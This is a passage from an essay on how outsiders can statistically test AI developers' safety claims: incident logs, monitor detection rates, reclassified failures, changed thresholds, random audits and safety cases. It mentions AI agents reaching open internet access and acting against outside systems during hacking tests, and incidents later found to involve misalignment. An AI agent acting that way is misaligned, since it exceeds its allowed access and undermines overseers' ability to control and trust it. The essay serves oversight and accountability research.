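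Missing logs are the weakest sign against a safety claim, since developers fail to keep records for ordinary reasons such as cost, privacy or a mistaken setting. They matter much more when the claim depends on the missing records. If a developer publishes a failure rate for a system it does not log, the claim is unsupported even if the rate is correct.

### Does the test punish candour?

Anthropic features heavily here largely because it has published so much. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other developers might conclude that saying less is safer.

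The procedure gives some protection against this because it compares failures with the developer's claim, not with zero. Suppose two developers each make 20,000 runs and each has 20 failures. The candid one claims a rate of one in 1,000, detects every failure and logs 20. The careless one claims one in 10,000, detects a tenth of its failures and logs two. Both logs seem to match the claims, and the careless developer looks ten times safer. But if staged tests reveal its detection rate, its log should contain an average of only 0.2 failures if its claim is true. The chance of logging two or more would then be under 2%, so the careless developer fails the test that the candid one passes.

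This test works only if someone has measured the detection rate. Until then, outsiders should treat a short incident log as very weak evidence of safety, because otherwise developers will benefit from not looking for incidents.

Candour can also earn a developer credit with critics. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi disputes many of the August report's arguments but finds it moderately reassuring overall, provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst. The blogger had expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected the company to reveal them all. But disclosure can backfire if a critic mistakes a count of exposed runs for a count of failures. In the same post, thezvi treats all 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's July review as having had open internet access, whereas Anthropic had described them as runs in which Claude *could* have obtained it.

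The procedure can't prevent bad publicity, but regulators could encourage candour by punishing a false or missing report more severely than the event it should have described.

### Changing what counts as a failure

A developer could also pass the test by reclassifying its failures. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It later studied three of them in depth and found misalignment, of varying severity, in all three. Someone who saw only the category totals could have drawn opposite conclusions from the same transcripts. This is another reason for the record to describe what the agent did.

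Developers can also change their thresholds. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The blogger thezvi thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to a weapon. The blogger also expects that any leading developer would change a threshold its model crossed in a seemingly harmless way.

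A definition can change for good reasons. When the NRC moved its lowest-scoring precursors out of the main list for 1987, readers could still see both totals. AI developers could likewise report results under both the old and new definitions for a year after any change.

Outsiders also need access to the events that the developer dismissed. Suppose a developer has dismissed 400 events as harmless. If an auditor picks 60 of them at random and agrees that all 60 were harmless, the developer has probably misclassified no more than about 5% of the 400, or 20 events. The developer must not choose the 60, and the auditor needs the original logs as well as the summaries.

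Anthropic has given METR access of roughly this kind for its investigation of the four incidents. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, lets employees share confidential information, and initially runs for eight weeks. OpenAI's investigators had a narrower remit, and both arrangements needed the developer's consent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers outside review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can demand such a review but had not done so for the August report.

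Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of that report with internal messages and documents. The published review describes one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticizes Anthropic for redacting an informative incident in full. A model is not an independent judge of its developer's claims about it, but the criticisms suggest what a human reviewer with the same access might find.

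If outsiders test only precise claims, developers will be tempted to stay vague, because a claim that risk is "low" can never fail the test, while a claim of "one in 5,000" might. Regulators and large customers could remove this advantage by treating untestable claims as no evidence and asking for a safety case instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case need not contain a failure rate, but one that did would be much easier to test.

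For example, a developer might state that its agents will act against outside systems in at most one hacking test in 5,000, and that its monitor catches 90% of such actions, as measured on several hundred staged ones. It might also promise to stop testing if it logs six such actions in 10,000 runs. If both figures are right, it should log about 1.8, and the chance of stopping needlessly is about 1%. If the agents act against outside systems five times as often as stated, the chance of stopping is 88%.
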